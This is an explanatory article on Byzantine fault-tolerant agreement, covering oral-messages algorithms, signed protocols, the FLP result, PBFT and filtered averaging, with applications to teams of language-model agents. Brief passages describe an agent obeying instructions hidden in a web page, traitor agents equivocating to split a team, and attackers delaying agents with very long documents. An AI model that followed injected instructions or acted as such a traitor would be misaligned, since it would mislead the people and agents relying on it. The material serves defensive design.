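The proof is by induction. It assumes that OM(m − 1) works and shows that OM(m) then works too. Suppose there are more than 3m generals and at most m traitors. If the commander is a traitor, at most m − 1 of the lieutenants are. There are at least 3m lieutenants, which is more than OM(m − 1) needs to tolerate m − 1 traitors. The loyal lieutenants therefore all agree on the value of each report in step 2, so they end up with identical lists and choose the same value.

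If the commander is loyal, all m traitors may be lieutenants, which is one more than OM(m − 1) can tolerate in general. But the loyal lieutenants only need to receive one another's reports correctly, and that takes fewer participants. Lamport and colleagues prove that OM(m) delivers a loyal commander's order if there are more than 2k + m generals and at most k of them are traitors. For OM(m − 1) with k = m, this requires more than 3m − 1 participants, and there are at least 3m lieutenants. Each loyal lieutenant therefore gets the right value from every other loyal one. At least 2m lieutenants are loyal and at most m are traitors, so the right value has a majority.

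The paper warns about informal reasoning, and this proof has since been checked by machine. Rushby (1992) describes two such checks in *Formal Verification of an Oral Messages Algorithm for Interactive Consistency*. In 1990, William Bevier and Bill Young verified the algorithm and proved that its fault tolerance is the best possible for its class. The work took them about a month, and they reported that the published proof had treated some difficulties lightly. Rushby doubted this and verified a version of the algorithm himself. His proof was straightforward and stayed close to the published one. The check was worth making because he had earlier found mistakes in the published analysis of a clock-synchronisation algorithm.

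### What it costs

Each extra traitor adds another round in which the lieutenants report what they were told. With seven generals and two traitors (m = 2), the commander sends 6 messages. Each of the 6 lieutenants then passes his value to the 5 others, which takes 30 messages. For each of those 6 values, the 5 recipients each tell the other 4 what they heard, which takes 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 more. The total is 156 messages, compared with 9 for four generals and one traitor, and 3,609 for ten generals and three traitors.

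These figures are for one order. To hold a vote, seven generals must each take a turn as commander, so they send 7 × 156 = 1,092 messages. If the generals were language-model agents and each message took a model call, the vote would need over a thousand calls.

OM(m) takes m + 1 rounds, the fewest possible in the worst case, but other algorithms need far fewer messages in large groups. The algorithm in *An Efficient Algorithm for Byzantine Agreement without Authentication* (Dolev, Fischer and colleagues, 1982) keeps the number of messages polynomial in n by using 2f + 3 rounds. With two traitors, it takes seven rounds instead of three.

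### When some lines are missing

OM(m) assumes that every general can send a messenger directly to every other. If some cannot, others must relay their messages, and a traitor who relays a message may change it.

Suppose four generals stand at the corners of a square and can communicate only with their neighbours. The commander's order reaches the general at the opposite corner through two lieutenants, one of whom reports "attack" and the other "retreat". If the commander is loyal, either order could be the real one, depending on which lieutenant is lying. The general must obey a loyal commander in both cases, but he can't tell them apart, so he would have to both attack and retreat. Four generals can normally reach agreement despite one traitor, but they can't in this network.

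A network's *connectivity* is the smallest number of participants whose removal would split it. The square has a connectivity of 2, because removing the two relays separates the other two generals. In *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment*, Dolev (1981) proved that agreement is possible if and only if f is less than a third of the participants (n ≥ 3f + 1) and less than half the connectivity (connectivity ≥ 2f + 1).

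A connectivity of 2f + 1 is enough because, by Menger's theorem, any two participants who aren't directly connected then have at least 2f + 1 routes between them that share no relays. A sender can put one copy of a message on each route. The f traitors can spoil at most f copies, so at least f + 1 arrive intact, and the receiver accepts a value that arrives by f + 1 separate routes. To prove that a lower connectivity is not enough, Fischer and colleagues again connect copies of a supposed solution into a larger network.

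The connectivity requirement is most demanding when the group is as small as possible. With one traitor, groups of four and ten both need a connectivity of 3. In the group of four, every pair must therefore have a direct line, but in the group of ten, a suitable network can give each participant as few as three neighbours. Dolev was surprised to find that the threshold stays the same even if the participants don't know the layout of the network. Each participant who relays a message adds the name of the neighbour it came from, so a false message always includes the name of at least one traitor.

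These thresholds apply when participants relay messages across the network and must agree exactly. Agents that only average numbers with their neighbours need a different condition.

### What the bound rules out

If n is at most 3f and nobody signs messages, every protocol fails under some combination of inputs, traitors and lies, but not every attack succeeds. For example, three generals who exchange opinions and follow the majority will agree if all of them are loyal, and also if one is a traitor who tells both colleagues the same thing. A team can therefore reach agreement in an experiment even though a third or more of its members misbehave, without contradicting the theorem, because the attackers may not have tried an attack that works.

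In the ring proof, the traitor only has to run the honest participants' programs with suitable inputs and forward the messages. Decentralized Thoughts' *Byzantine Agreement is impossible for n≤3f* (2019) states that, in general, the attacker must be able to simulate n + f participants, or four in a group of three with one traitor. The proof fails if the attacker cannot do this. Unforgeable signatures prevent the simulation because the traitor cannot produce another participant's signed messages. A protocol can also prevent it by requiring more computation than the attacker can perform.

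The ring proof doesn't depend on how well the three programs are designed or whether they are written as explicit rules, so it also applies to three language-model agents that exchange private, unsigned messages. The randomness in their answers replaces the coin tosses. An attacker who can run the same models with the same prompts can carry out the attacks in the table, and at least one of those attacks will make the team fail at least a third of the time. The guarantee of OM(m) is harder to apply to such agents, because it holds only if more than two thirds of them pass on exactly what they received and count the majority correctly every time.

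## What do signed messages change?

If participants sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature, three generals can agree despite one traitor. The loyal lieutenants can also all follow the same order from a commander, no matter how many traitors there are. Voting, however, still needs an honest majority.

### Proving what the commander said

In the three-general argument, Lieutenant 1 has an order to attack, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether the commander or Lieutenant 2 is lying. Lamport and colleagues remove this doubt by also assuming (A4) that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or change what he signed without detection, and that anyone can check a signature.

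Lieutenant 2 must now show the signed order he claims to have received. If the commander is loyal, he signed only "attack", so Lieutenant 2 has no signed "retreat" to show and Lieutenant 1 attacks. If the commander is a traitor who signed both orders, the lieutenants exchange them and each has both. They know he is a traitor because only he could have signed them. Both then follow a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating when orders conflict.

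Without signatures, a lieutenant still knows who sent him a message, but he can't prove it to anyone else. *Simple-IT* (Yu, Losa and colleagues, 2026) calls the missing property transferability. Even with signatures, he can't prove that someone sent him nothing, as Chen and Wan explain in *Reducing Round Complexity of Byzantine Broadcast*. If Lieutenant 1 complains that Lieutenant 2 never answered him, a third lieutenant can't tell whether Lieutenant 2 stayed silent or Lieutenant 1 threw the answer away.

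Signatures also make a sparse network usable. If four generals stand at the corners of a square and each can message only the two adjacent generals, a traitor relaying a signed order can withhold it but cannot alter it, so one honest route is enough. Lamport and colleagues prove that signed messages suffice for agreement whenever the loyal generals can all reach one another through loyal generals.

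### The Dolev–Strong protocol

Lieutenants who forward signed orders can still disagree if a traitorous commander sends an order too late to be forwarded. Decentralized Thoughts describes a two-round attempt to tolerate one traitor. The commander sends a signed order in round 1, and the lieutenants forward it in round 2. Each lieutenant obeys if he has seen exactly one order and otherwise follows a default. A traitorous commander can stay silent in round 1 and send an order to a single lieutenant in round 2. That lieutenant obeys it but has no round left to forward it, so the others follow the default.

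Dolev and Strong (1982), in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, solved this by requiring more signatures on a message the later it arrives. Their protocol tolerates up to f Byzantine participants:

1. In round 1, the sender signs its value and sends it to everyone.
2. In round r, a participant accepts a value only if it arrives with r different signatures, including the sender's but not the participant's own.
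3. A participant that accepts a value before the last round adds its signature and sends the value to everyone in the next round. It does this for the first two values it accepts and ignores any others.
4. After round f + 1, a participant that has accepted exactly one value decides on it. Otherwise it decides on the default.

Validity follows from A4. An honest sender signs one value and sends it to everyone in round 1, and no one can forge its signature on another value.

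For agreement, suppose an honest participant accepts a value in round r, before the last round. It adds its signature and sends the value to everyone, so in the next round any honest participant that has not already accepted the value receives it with r + 1 signatures and accepts it. If an honest participant instead accepts a value in the last round, f + 1, the value carries f + 1 signatures. At most f participants are Byzantine, so at least one signer is honest and has already sent the value to everyone.

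Either way, a value that one honest participant accepts reaches all the others. The limit of two values does not prevent agreement. If the sender signs more than two, honest participants may hold different sets of values, but each holds at least two and so decides on the default.

Lamport and colleagues had published a very similar algorithm, but according to Decentralized Thoughts, they did not explicitly say that participants must reject a message with too few signatures for its round. Dolev and Strong also reduced the number of messages. With ten generals, three of them traitors, their algorithm has the honest generals send at most 2 × 10 × 9 = 180 messages, compared with 3,609 for the unsigned algorithm OM(3). Both take four rounds.

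### Four participants, two traitors

Suppose the commander and Lieutenant 3 are traitors. Then f is 2 and the protocol takes three rounds. Without signatures, a group would need seven members to tolerate two traitors.

In round 1, the commander sends a signed "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 2. He has also signed "retreat", and the traitors want only Lieutenant 1 to accept it. With two conflicting orders he would follow the default and retreat, while Lieutenant 2 attacked. The traitors can choose when to show him the second order:

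| Round in which Lieutenant 1 receives "retreat" | Signatures on it | Does he accept it? | What Lieutenant 2 receives from him | Both decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commander | Yes | "Retreat" in round 2, with two signatures | Retreat |
| 2 | Commander, Lieutenant 3 | Yes | "Retreat" in round 3, with three signatures | Retreat |
| 3 | Commander, Lieutenant 3 | No, he needs three | Nothing | Attack |

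To succeed in round 3, the traitors would need Lieutenant 2's signature on "retreat". But Lieutenant 2 signs an order only after accepting it, and then both honest lieutenants would have that order.

### One sender or a vote

The protocol achieves broadcast for any f < n, but consensus on everyone's inputs requires n > 2f. *Byzantine Consensus in the Partially Authenticated Setting* (Lenzen, Loss and colleagues, 2026) states both thresholds for a synchronous group in which everyone has a key.

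An example with two participants shows why consensus needs more. Suppose A has input 1, B has input 0, and both follow the protocol. A can't rule out that B is a traitor who made up its input but otherwise follows the protocol. A would then be the only honest participant, so validity requires it to decide 1. By the same reasoning B must decide 0, and they disagree. Signatures can't help, because a traitor can lie about its own input without forging a message. A larger group with n at most 2f fails in the same way if we divide it into two parts of at most f members each and give each part a different input.

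If most participants are honest, each can broadcast its input using Dolev–Strong and then take the majority value of the resulting list. If most are traitors, the honest participants still end up with the same list and can agree on a decision, but the traitors may have chosen that decision because they supplied most of the entries.

Broadcast can also fail for a client that was offline and asks for the result later. Whether a server accepts a message depends on the round in which it arrived, and the server can't prove to the client when that was. According to Decentralized Thoughts, the protocol therefore doesn't work for such clients if half or more of the servers are faulty.

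### Why it takes f + 1 rounds

Dolev and Strong prove that no deterministic protocol can guarantee broadcast in f rounds if n is greater than f + 1. This is true even with signatures, and even if the faulty participants only fail to pass messages on.

The smallest case has three generals, one possible traitor and a single round. Suppose the commander sends "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and nothing to Lieutenant 2. Lieutenant 1 sees what he would see if a loyal commander had ordered everyone to attack, so he attacks. Lieutenant 2 must therefore attack too, even though he heard nothing. Now suppose the commander sends "retreat" to Lieutenant 1 and nothing to Lieutenant 2. By the same argument, Lieutenant 2 must retreat. But he received the same messages in both cases, so he can't attack in one and retreat in the other.

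A second round would let Lieutenant 1 show Lieutenant 2 the order he received. Lieutenant 1 would hide it only if he were faulty too. The general proof changes one message at a time in this way and uses at most one faulty participant per round to hide the changes. Having f faulty participants is enough to do this for f rounds, but not for f + 1.

Randomised protocols can finish sooner on average. With an honest majority, Chen and Wan's broadcast protocol takes an expected 8 rounds if the attacker must choose its traitors in advance, and 10 if it can take over participants along the way. These averages don't grow with the number of participants. With 101 participants and 50 traitors, Dolev–Strong would take 51 rounds.

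Whether this was also possible with a dishonest majority remained an open question for more than three decades. *Expected Constant Round Byzantine Broadcast under Dishonest Majority* (Wan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives a protocol whose expected number of rounds is at most a constant times (n/(n − f))². This bound depends on the proportion of honest participants, not on the size of the group. If a tenth are honest, (n/(n − f))² is 100 for a group of any size, whereas Dolev–Strong would take 91 rounds with 100 participants and 90,001 with 100,000. A small team therefore gains little from the newer protocol.

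The protocol uses even complaints that nobody can prove. Each participant keeps a graph of who still trusts whom. When one participant signs a complaint that another was silent, everyone removes the link between them, since at least one of the two must be faulty. Honest participants never lose their links to each other, so an honest participant can lose at most f links. Anyone who has lost more than f must be faulty.

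Wan and colleagues assume that a trusted party sets up the keys and that an attacker who takes over a participant can't erase messages the participant has already sent. They also cite a lower bound on the number of rounds proportional to n/(n − f), where n is the number of participants and f is the number that are faulty. So if only a handful of participants are honest, even a randomised protocol needs more rounds as the group grows.

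### When only some members hold keys

In some blockchains, the validators that vote on new blocks have registered keys, while other computers come and go without them. Lenzen and colleagues work out how many traitors such a group can tolerate if s of its n members have keys. For consensus, f can be at most the larger of ⌈s/2⌉ and ⌈n/3⌉, minus one. For broadcast by a member with a key, their protocol tolerates any f with 3f < n + 2s. In a group of ten, this gives:

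| Members with keys | Traitors tolerated in broadcast by a key holder | Traitors tolerated in consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 10 | 9 | 4 |

Giving signing keys to as many as eight members of a group of ten doesn't increase the number of traitors that consensus can tolerate. The group can already tolerate three without signatures. The key holders could decide among themselves and tell the rest, but that requires an honest majority of key holders, so eight of them can also tolerate only three traitors.

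Broadcast benefits more from extra keys, because a single honest key holder can keep a chain of signatures growing. A member without a key can't add a signature, so it passes the chain to those who can. If all the key holders are traitors, few of the other members are, so those members can reach agreement with an unsigned protocol. The members don't know which case they are in, so the protocol has to cover both. Lenzen and colleagues prove that the protocol's threshold is the best possible for deterministic protocols, but some randomised protocols that use long-lived secrets might exceed it.

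### What signatures cost

Unforgeability depends on a computation being too hard to carry out, and the limits of what people can compute are moving. In September 2026, Weis used Claude to factor an 896-bit challenge number of the kind that protects RSA signatures (*RSA-896*, 2026). A larger warning came in December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that, as of 4 December, the US government had not said which schemes were affected. Valsorda infers from official advice that they probably include Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026).

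If an attacker can forge signatures, the four participants in the example lose their guarantee against two traitors. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. But Yu and colleagues found that switching to ML-DSA-65, one of the standard schemes, doubled the latency of a modern consensus protocol. Standard post-quantum signatures are at least ten times as large as Ed25519 signatures.

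Yu and colleagues instead propose Simple-IT, a protocol without signatures. It authenticates each channel with secret-key cryptography, which takes less computation, and tolerates f faults among 3f + 1 participants. They tested two versions on 50 machines across three continents. One had lower latency and higher throughput than a comparable signed protocol. The other matched its signed counterpart's throughput before saturation, with at most 10% more latency. Both versions are designed for partial synchrony, where signatures would not raise the one-third limit on faults. A synchronous group that relies on signatures to tolerate more faults would lose that extra tolerance without them.

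### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that somebody used a participant's key to sign a message, but the message may be false. An altimeter can sign a height that is 300 metres too high, and Dolev–Strong will deliver that height to every flight computer. The same applies to a language-model agent that signs a wrong answer.

Old signatures also remain valid. If a general signs "attack" on Monday, a traitor can present the same order on Tuesday. Participants in Chen and Wan's protocol therefore sign the round number along with each message, which prevents reuse in a later round.

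A signature doesn't show who controlled the signer, either. If software signs whatever a language model writes, an agent that obeys instructions hidden in a web page still produces valid signatures. Wan and colleagues describe an attack, due to Hirt and Zikas, that cancels an honest sender's message. The attacker waits to see what the sender has signed. If it dislikes the message, it takes over the sender, signs a contradictory message and circulates both, so that everyone falls back on the default value. Wan and colleagues don't count this as a failure of validity, because their definition covers only senders that stay honest until the protocol ends. A team of agents using Dolev–Strong would still agree, but it would discard an instruction that was genuine when the sender signed it.

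## Can agreement survive delayed messages?

The unsigned algorithm OM(m) and the signed Dolev–Strong protocol both rely on a known limit on message delay. Without one, a deterministic protocol can still prevent honest participants from disagreeing, but it can't also guarantee that they will decide, even if the only possible fault is one participant crashing.

### The Fischer–Lynch–Paterson theorem

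*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved this under conditions that otherwise favour the participants. Nobody lies, the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, and at most one participant stops. The protocol succeeds if even one participant decides. However, messages can take arbitrarily long and arrive in any order, and participants cannot detect a crash or use time-outs.

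A situation is *undecided* if the group could still reach either decision, depending on which messages arrive first and who crashes. The proof first shows that some starting situation is undecided. If three generals all favour retreat, they must retreat, and if all three favour attack, they must attack. Suppose every starting situation had a fixed outcome. Then, if the generals' opinions were changed one at a time from retreat to attack, changing one particular general's opinion would switch the outcome. But if that general crashes before sending anything, the other two can't know which opinion he held, so they decide the same thing either way. This contradicts the supposedly fixed outcome in one of the two situations, so that situation was undecided.

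Harvard's course notes *Fischer-Lynch-Paterson impossibility* summarize the rest of the argument. If the protocol always finishes, the group must at some point reach an undecided situation in which any next step will settle the outcome. One possible step makes attack certain and another makes retreat certain. Both steps must belong to the same general, because steps by different generals could happen in either order with the same result, and that result would have to lead to both attack and retreat.

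The outcome therefore depends on which message this one general receives next. Suppose he receives it and falls silent. The others must decide without him, because he may have crashed, and however many times they try to reach him, his silence won't show whether he has. If they attack, he may only have been slow, and the message may have made retreat certain. If they retreat, it may have made attack certain.

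Fischer and colleagues' proof shows how to keep the group undecided forever in a run where every message is delivered and nobody crashes. The participants fail to decide because they have to allow for a crash that never happens. Gafni and Losa give a procedure that constructs such a run for any proposed protocol.

Whether agreement can be guaranteed despite crashes depends on when they happen. Fischer and colleagues also give a protocol that always reaches a decision if a majority of the participants are working at the start and none crash later. The participants don't need to know at the start which others have crashed.

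### Tossing coins

The theorem does not cover protocols that only have to finish with probability 1. Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, who knew the result from an earlier version, found one that tolerates crashes as long as a majority survives (n > 2f). Each round goes as follows:

1. Every participant sends its current value to all and waits for n − f values.
2. If more than n/2 of them are the same, it proposes that value to everyone. Otherwise it reports that it found no majority. It then waits for n − f of these second messages.
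3. If it receives more than f proposals, it decides on the proposed value. If it receives at least one, it adopts the value for the next round. If it receives none, it tosses a coin to choose its next value.

Participants never wait for more than n − f messages, because the other f may never come. Two different values can't both be proposed in the same round, because each would need a majority. A participant decides on a value only after more than f participants have proposed it. Every other participant misses at most f messages, so it sees at least one of those proposals, adopts the value and decides on it in the next round.

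If nobody decides, the coins may eventually give everyone the same value. As Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains, an endless run is still possible, but its probability is zero. Agreement may take many rounds, however. If all three members of a group toss coins, the coins match one time in four, but with ten members they match one time in 512.

Ben-Or's version for Byzantine faults needs n > 5f, and he did not know whether a smaller group could tolerate f faults. In *Asynchronous Consensus and Broadcast Protocols* (1985), Bracha and Toueg proved that n > 3f is necessary and sufficient. They put the randomness in the message system instead of the participants by assuming that any message has some chance of arriving in time to count.

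Michael Rabin avoided the long wait for separate coins to match by giving everyone the same coin. In his *Byzantine Generals* (1983), a trusted dealer chooses a series of random bits in advance and splits each into shares. Recovering a bit takes shares from at least f + 1 participants. Honest participants reveal their shares only after they have collected one another's values, so the traitors can't adapt their earlier messages to the coin. The participants reach agreement in an expected four rounds, regardless of the group's size. But they have to trust the dealer, and the version for unlimited delays requires n > 10f.

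### Waiting for the network to recover

Protocols can avoid the theorem's impossibility result without coin flips by assuming partial synchrony. Dwork and colleagues studied networks where a limit on message delay exists but is unknown, and networks where the limit is known but holds only after the global stabilization time (GST). They rejected guessing a limit and treating anyone who exceeds it as faulty, because a guess that is too short could soon make every participant count as faulty, and a protocol's guarantees don't cover what faulty participants decide.

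A protocol that works for every possible GST must be safe even if the network never recovers. If two honest participants could reach different decisions during an outage, the network could still recover after they had done so, and the protocol would have failed in a case it was supposed to handle. So only termination can depend on the network's recovery, and that recovery need not last forever. With crashes, or with Byzantine faults and signatures, Dwork and colleagues' basic protocols need at most 4(n + 1) rounds of reliable delivery, or 20 for a group of four.

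This safety requires n > 3f for Byzantine faults, even with signatures. Take three generals, A, B and C, one of whom may be a traitor:

- If A and B favour attack and C has crashed, A and B must eventually attack without hearing from C.
- If B and C favour retreat and A has crashed, B and C must eventually retreat without hearing from A.
- Now suppose nobody has crashed, but B is a traitor and the messengers between A and C are slow. A favours attack and C favours retreat. B acts towards A as in the first case and towards C as in the second, so A attacks and C retreats.

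B has signed both sets of messages with his own key, so he has forged nothing. A and C could expose him by comparing his messages, but their messengers arrive after they have acted. A can't wait to hear from C, because C may have crashed, and then A and B would have to decide without him. C can't wait for A for the same reason. With a known limit on message delay, as in Dolev–Strong, they would have time to compare messages before acting. The same argument applies to larger groups with n at most 3f, divided into three parts of at most f members each.

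A protocol can be designed to work whether or not messages arrive on time, but tolerating more traitors when messages are on time means tolerating fewer when they are late. *Synchronous Consensus with Optimal Asynchronous Fallback Guarantees* (2019) proves that, with signatures, a protocol with *n* participants can tolerate *s* traitors in a synchronous network and *a* traitors in an asynchronous one only if *a* + 2*s* < *n*. Ten participants can therefore tolerate four traitors when messages are on time and one when they aren't. A protocol designed for asynchronous networks could tolerate three in either case.

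### Keeping copies of a service identical

Most systems need to agree on more than one value. If a bank keeps several copies of its accounts, each copy must process the same payments in the same order, or one may accept a payment that another rejects for lack of funds. The usual solution is *state machine replication*, in which the servers start in the same state and apply the same deterministic updates in the same order, so they all go through the same states (Babay, 2020, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, lecture slides). This determinism is hard to achieve with language models that sample their answers.

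The servers need consensus to settle the order. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, the paper that Babay's slides present, designed a protocol for this, known as PBFT. It uses 3f + 1 servers, or *replicas*, of which at most f are Byzantine. One replica, the *primary*, leads the others, which are called backups. The period under one primary is a *view*. A client sends a request to the primary, and the replicas handle it in three phases:

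1. **Pre-prepare.** The primary gives the request a sequence number and sends this assignment to the backups.
2. **Prepare.** Each backup that accepts the assignment tells all the other replicas. A replica has *prepared* the request once it holds the primary's assignment and matching prepare messages from 2f backups, which can include itself.
3. **Commit.** Each replica that has prepared the request tells all the others. Once a replica has 2f + 1 matching commit messages, it executes the request after all those with lower numbers.

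The replicas then reply directly to the client, which accepts a result when f + 1 of them report it, because at least one of those replicas must be honest.

### Four replicas, one of them a traitor

With f = 1, there are four replicas, and any three form a *quorum*, a set large enough to settle a decision. If a quorum required all four, the traitor could block every decision by never answering, and if it required only two, two separate pairs could make different decisions. Any two quorums of three share at least 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 members, and at most one of those is the traitor, so at least one is honest. In general, two quorums of 2f + 1 share at least f + 1 members.

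Suppose Replica 0 is the primary and the traitor, and an account holds enough money to pay Alice or Bob but not both. Replica 0 assigns sequence number 7 to Alice's payment in its messages to Replicas 1 and 2, but to Bob's in its message to Replica 3. Replicas 1 and 2 and the primary support Alice's payment, forming a quorum of three. Only Replica 3 and the primary support Bob's. An honest replica never supports two requests with the same number in the same view, so Bob's payment can't also get a quorum.

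The replicas need the commit phase in case the primary has to be replaced. Suppose Replica 1 paid Alice as soon as it had prepared her payment, while Replica 2 was still waiting for a delayed message. A new primary that heard only from Replicas 0, 2 and 3 might not learn about Alice's payment, and could give number 7 to Bob's payment instead. With the commit phase, Replica 1 waits to pay Alice until three replicas, at least two of them honest, have reported preparing her payment.

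### Changing the primary

A backup starts a timer when it receives a request. If the timer runs out before the request is executed, the backup stops taking part in the current view and asks for the next one, in which the next replica in a fixed order becomes primary. A single traitor among four can't force this change by asking for it, because at least two replicas must ask. It can cause a change by misbehaving as primary, but it can't be primary for two views in a row.

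The new primary needs view-change messages from three replicas, counting its own, before it can start. Each message includes signed proof of the requests its sender has prepared. If any honest replica has paid Alice, at least two honest replicas have prepared her payment. Any three of the four replicas include at least one of those two, so the new primary receives the proof and must assign number 7 to Alice's payment again. The backups repeat its calculation and reject an incorrect result.

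Each time a new view fails to make progress, the replicas double the time-out for the next one. As long as message delays don't keep growing faster than the time-outs, the replicas eventually stay in one view long enough to execute the request. If two of the four replicas become unreachable, the other two stop executing new requests. When one returns, the three replicas can continue without having to reconcile conflicting records.

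Castro and Liskov built a file system on PBFT that ran only 3% slower than a standard unreplicated one. They measured it during normal operation, and their software could not yet change the primary.

Whether a protocol recovers after an outage can depend on whether the network delayed messages or lost them. Abraham and colleagues compare PBFT with Simplex, a more recent protocol. In Simplex, a replica can vote only if it has proof that the group skipped certain earlier views. If the network lost those proofs and nobody resends them, Simplex may never make another decision. Resending them all can take an unlimited number of messages. PBFT avoids this problem because replicas resend the necessary information at each change of view.

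### When an agent is slow

An AI agent may answer one message in seconds and take twenty minutes on the next because it has to search the web or run tests. When a time-out expires, the other agents can't tell whether the missing agent is still working, has crashed or is a traitor keeping silent. A longer time-out makes it less likely that the agent is still working, but can't rule it out.

A team that expels late members and takes a majority vote among the rest can lose its honest majority. Suppose a team has three honest agents and one traitor. If it expels two of the honest agents for being slow, the remaining one no longer outnumbers the traitor. Castro and Liskov criticised two earlier systems, Rampart and SecureRing, for a similar weakness. An attacker could delay honest members until the group excluded them, which is usually easier than taking control of them. A very long document might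 be enough to delay a language-model agent.

In PBFT, a time-out can change the leader, but it doesn't remove any agents or make the quorum smaller. If one of four agents is slow, the other three can continue. If the traitor also stays silent, the remaining two must wait for the slow agent. Waiting delays their decision but keeps them from making one that the slow agent could later contradict. Groups of language models can also stall when every message arrives on time, and a longer time-out won't fix that.

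A synchronous protocol with signatures could tolerate more traitors, but each round would have to last longer than the slowest honest answer. With twenty-minute rounds, Dolev–Strong would take forty minutes to tolerate one traitor, and an honest agent that took twenty-one minutes would count as the one fault allowed. PBFT can start with much shorter time-outs. If the first is 10 seconds and the time-out doubles after each failed attempt, the eighth attempt allows 1,280 seconds, enough for a twenty-minute answer.

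## How do agents agree when each hears only its neighbours?

A robot in a swarm or a sensor in a field may hear only the few others within radio range. The group could relay messages across the network, as in Dolev's 1981 protocol, but that takes a lot of traffic. Averaging uses less. Each agent repeatedly discards the most extreme of its neighbours' numbers and averages the rest with its own. The honest agents' numbers then move as close together as needed, provided the network has enough links in the right places.

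### One stubborn agent

Suppose each agent i holds a number x_i[t] at time step t, such as a heading or a temperature estimate. It sends the number to its neighbours and then replaces it with a weighted average:

x_i[t+1] = Σ w_ij[t] · x_j[t]

The sum runs over agent i and its neighbours. The weights add up to 1, and none is below a fixed positive minimum. If every agent follows this rule and at least one agent's information can reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries, the agents' numbers converge to a common value.

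One agent can ruin this by never changing its number. For example, four agents might all hear one another and give every value equal weight. Three are honest and start with 0, 4 and 8, while the fourth always sends 100. After one step, each honest agent holds (0 + 4 + 8 + 100)/4 = 28. The honest agents now agree, but on a number far above any of their starting values. The next two steps take them to 46 and then 59.5. Each step removes a quarter of the remaining distance to 100, so they converge to 100.

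### Discarding the extremes

In 1986, Danny Dolev, Nancy Lynch and three co-authors introduced approximate agreement, in which the honest participants must end up with values close to one another and within the range of their starting values. To tolerate F faulty participants, each participant in their algorithm ignores the F largest and F smallest values it receives and averages a selection of the rest. Kieckhafer and Azadmanesh extended this in 1994 to a family of algorithms called Mean-Subsequence-Reduced (MSR). Most of the early work assumed that every participant could hear all the others.

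In 2013, LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, worked out which other networks would do. Their version of the algorithm is Weighted Mean-Subsequence-Reduced, or W-MSR. At each time step, an honest agent does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Of the values strictly larger than its own, it discards the F largest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. Of the values strictly smaller than its own, it discards the F smallest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
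3. It takes a weighted average of its own value and the values that are left.

If J_i[t] is the set containing agent i and its neighbours, and R_i[t] is the set of neighbours whose values it has just discarded, the update is

x_i[t+1] = Σ w_ij[t] · x_j[t], summed over every j in J_i[t] but not in R_i[t].

The older MSR rule could discard an agent's own value if it was among the extremes, but W-MSR always keeps that value because it is the only one the agent can be sure is honest.

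Here is the first step for the same four agents with F = 1 and equal weights:

| Agent's value | Values it hears | Discarded | Averaged | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 8, 100 | 100 | 0, 4, 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 0, 8, 100 | 0, 100 | 4, 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 0, 4, 100 | 0, 100 | 4, 8 | 6 |

In the second step, the agent at 4 discards the 100 and averages 4, 6 and 6, which gives 5.33. The other two discard 4 and 100 and stay at 6. The first agent's distance from 6 shrinks to a third at every further step, and after ten steps in all it is about 0.0001. It never reaches exactly 6, so the designer has to choose an acceptable distance.

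An agent running W-MSR needs to know F and hear its neighbours. It doesn't need to know how many agents there are or how the network is laid out, and it doesn't try to identify the attackers. The rule takes only a few lines of code and could also filter the numbers that language-model agents send one another.

### Why honest values stay in range

Let m and M be the smallest and largest honest values at some step. If an honest agent hears a value above M, an attacker must have sent it. At most F of the agent's neighbours are attackers, so it hears at most F such values. These are larger than its own value and any honest neighbour's, so the agent removes them all when it discards the F largest. In the same way, it discards every value below m. The values it averages therefore all lie between m and M, and so does the result.

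The range of honest values can shrink from one step to the next, but it can't grow. This is true on any network, even one with too few links for the agents ever to agree. It is also true if the attackers equivocate, because the argument depends only on what one agent hears at one step.

The guarantee depends on F being large enough. If a second attacker joined the four agents and also sent 100, the agent at 0 would discard only one of the two 100s, average 0, 4, 8 and 100, and move to 28.

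### A well-connected network that never agrees

Dolev's relaying protocol works only if the network's connectivity is high enough. LeBlanc and colleagues show that connectivity does not determine whether agents can agree when they filter the values they receive from their neighbours.

In one example, eight agents are split into two groups of four. Each agent hears the other three in its own group and exactly two in the other group. With F = 2, the first group starts at 0 and the second at 10. An agent in the first group hears three 0s and two 10s, discards both 10s and stays at 0. An agent in the second group likewise discards both 0s and stays at 10. The two groups never agree, even though no agent is malicious.

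This network has eight members and a connectivity of 5, so it meets both of Dolev's conditions for exact agreement despite two Byzantine participants. But Dolev's protocol relays values along separate routes, whereas an agent that filters receives only its neighbours' current values and can't tell two honest neighbours with unusual values from two attackers.

The gap can be much wider in larger networks. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram, 2022) describes a network of two fully connected halves, where each agent has only one neighbour in the other half. With 100 agents, the network's connectivity is 50, yet filtering with F = 1 is enough to keep the two halves from agreeing.

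### Robust networks

The eight agents are stuck because none has enough neighbours in the other group. If an agent at 0 heard three 10s, it could discard only two, and the third would raise its value.

LeBlanc and colleagues turn this into a definition. A group of agents is *r-reachable* if at least one member has r or more neighbours outside the group. A network is *r-robust* if, for any two non-empty groups with no members in common, at least one is r-reachable. The two groups together don't have to include every agent. The eight-agent network is 2-robust but not 3-robust.

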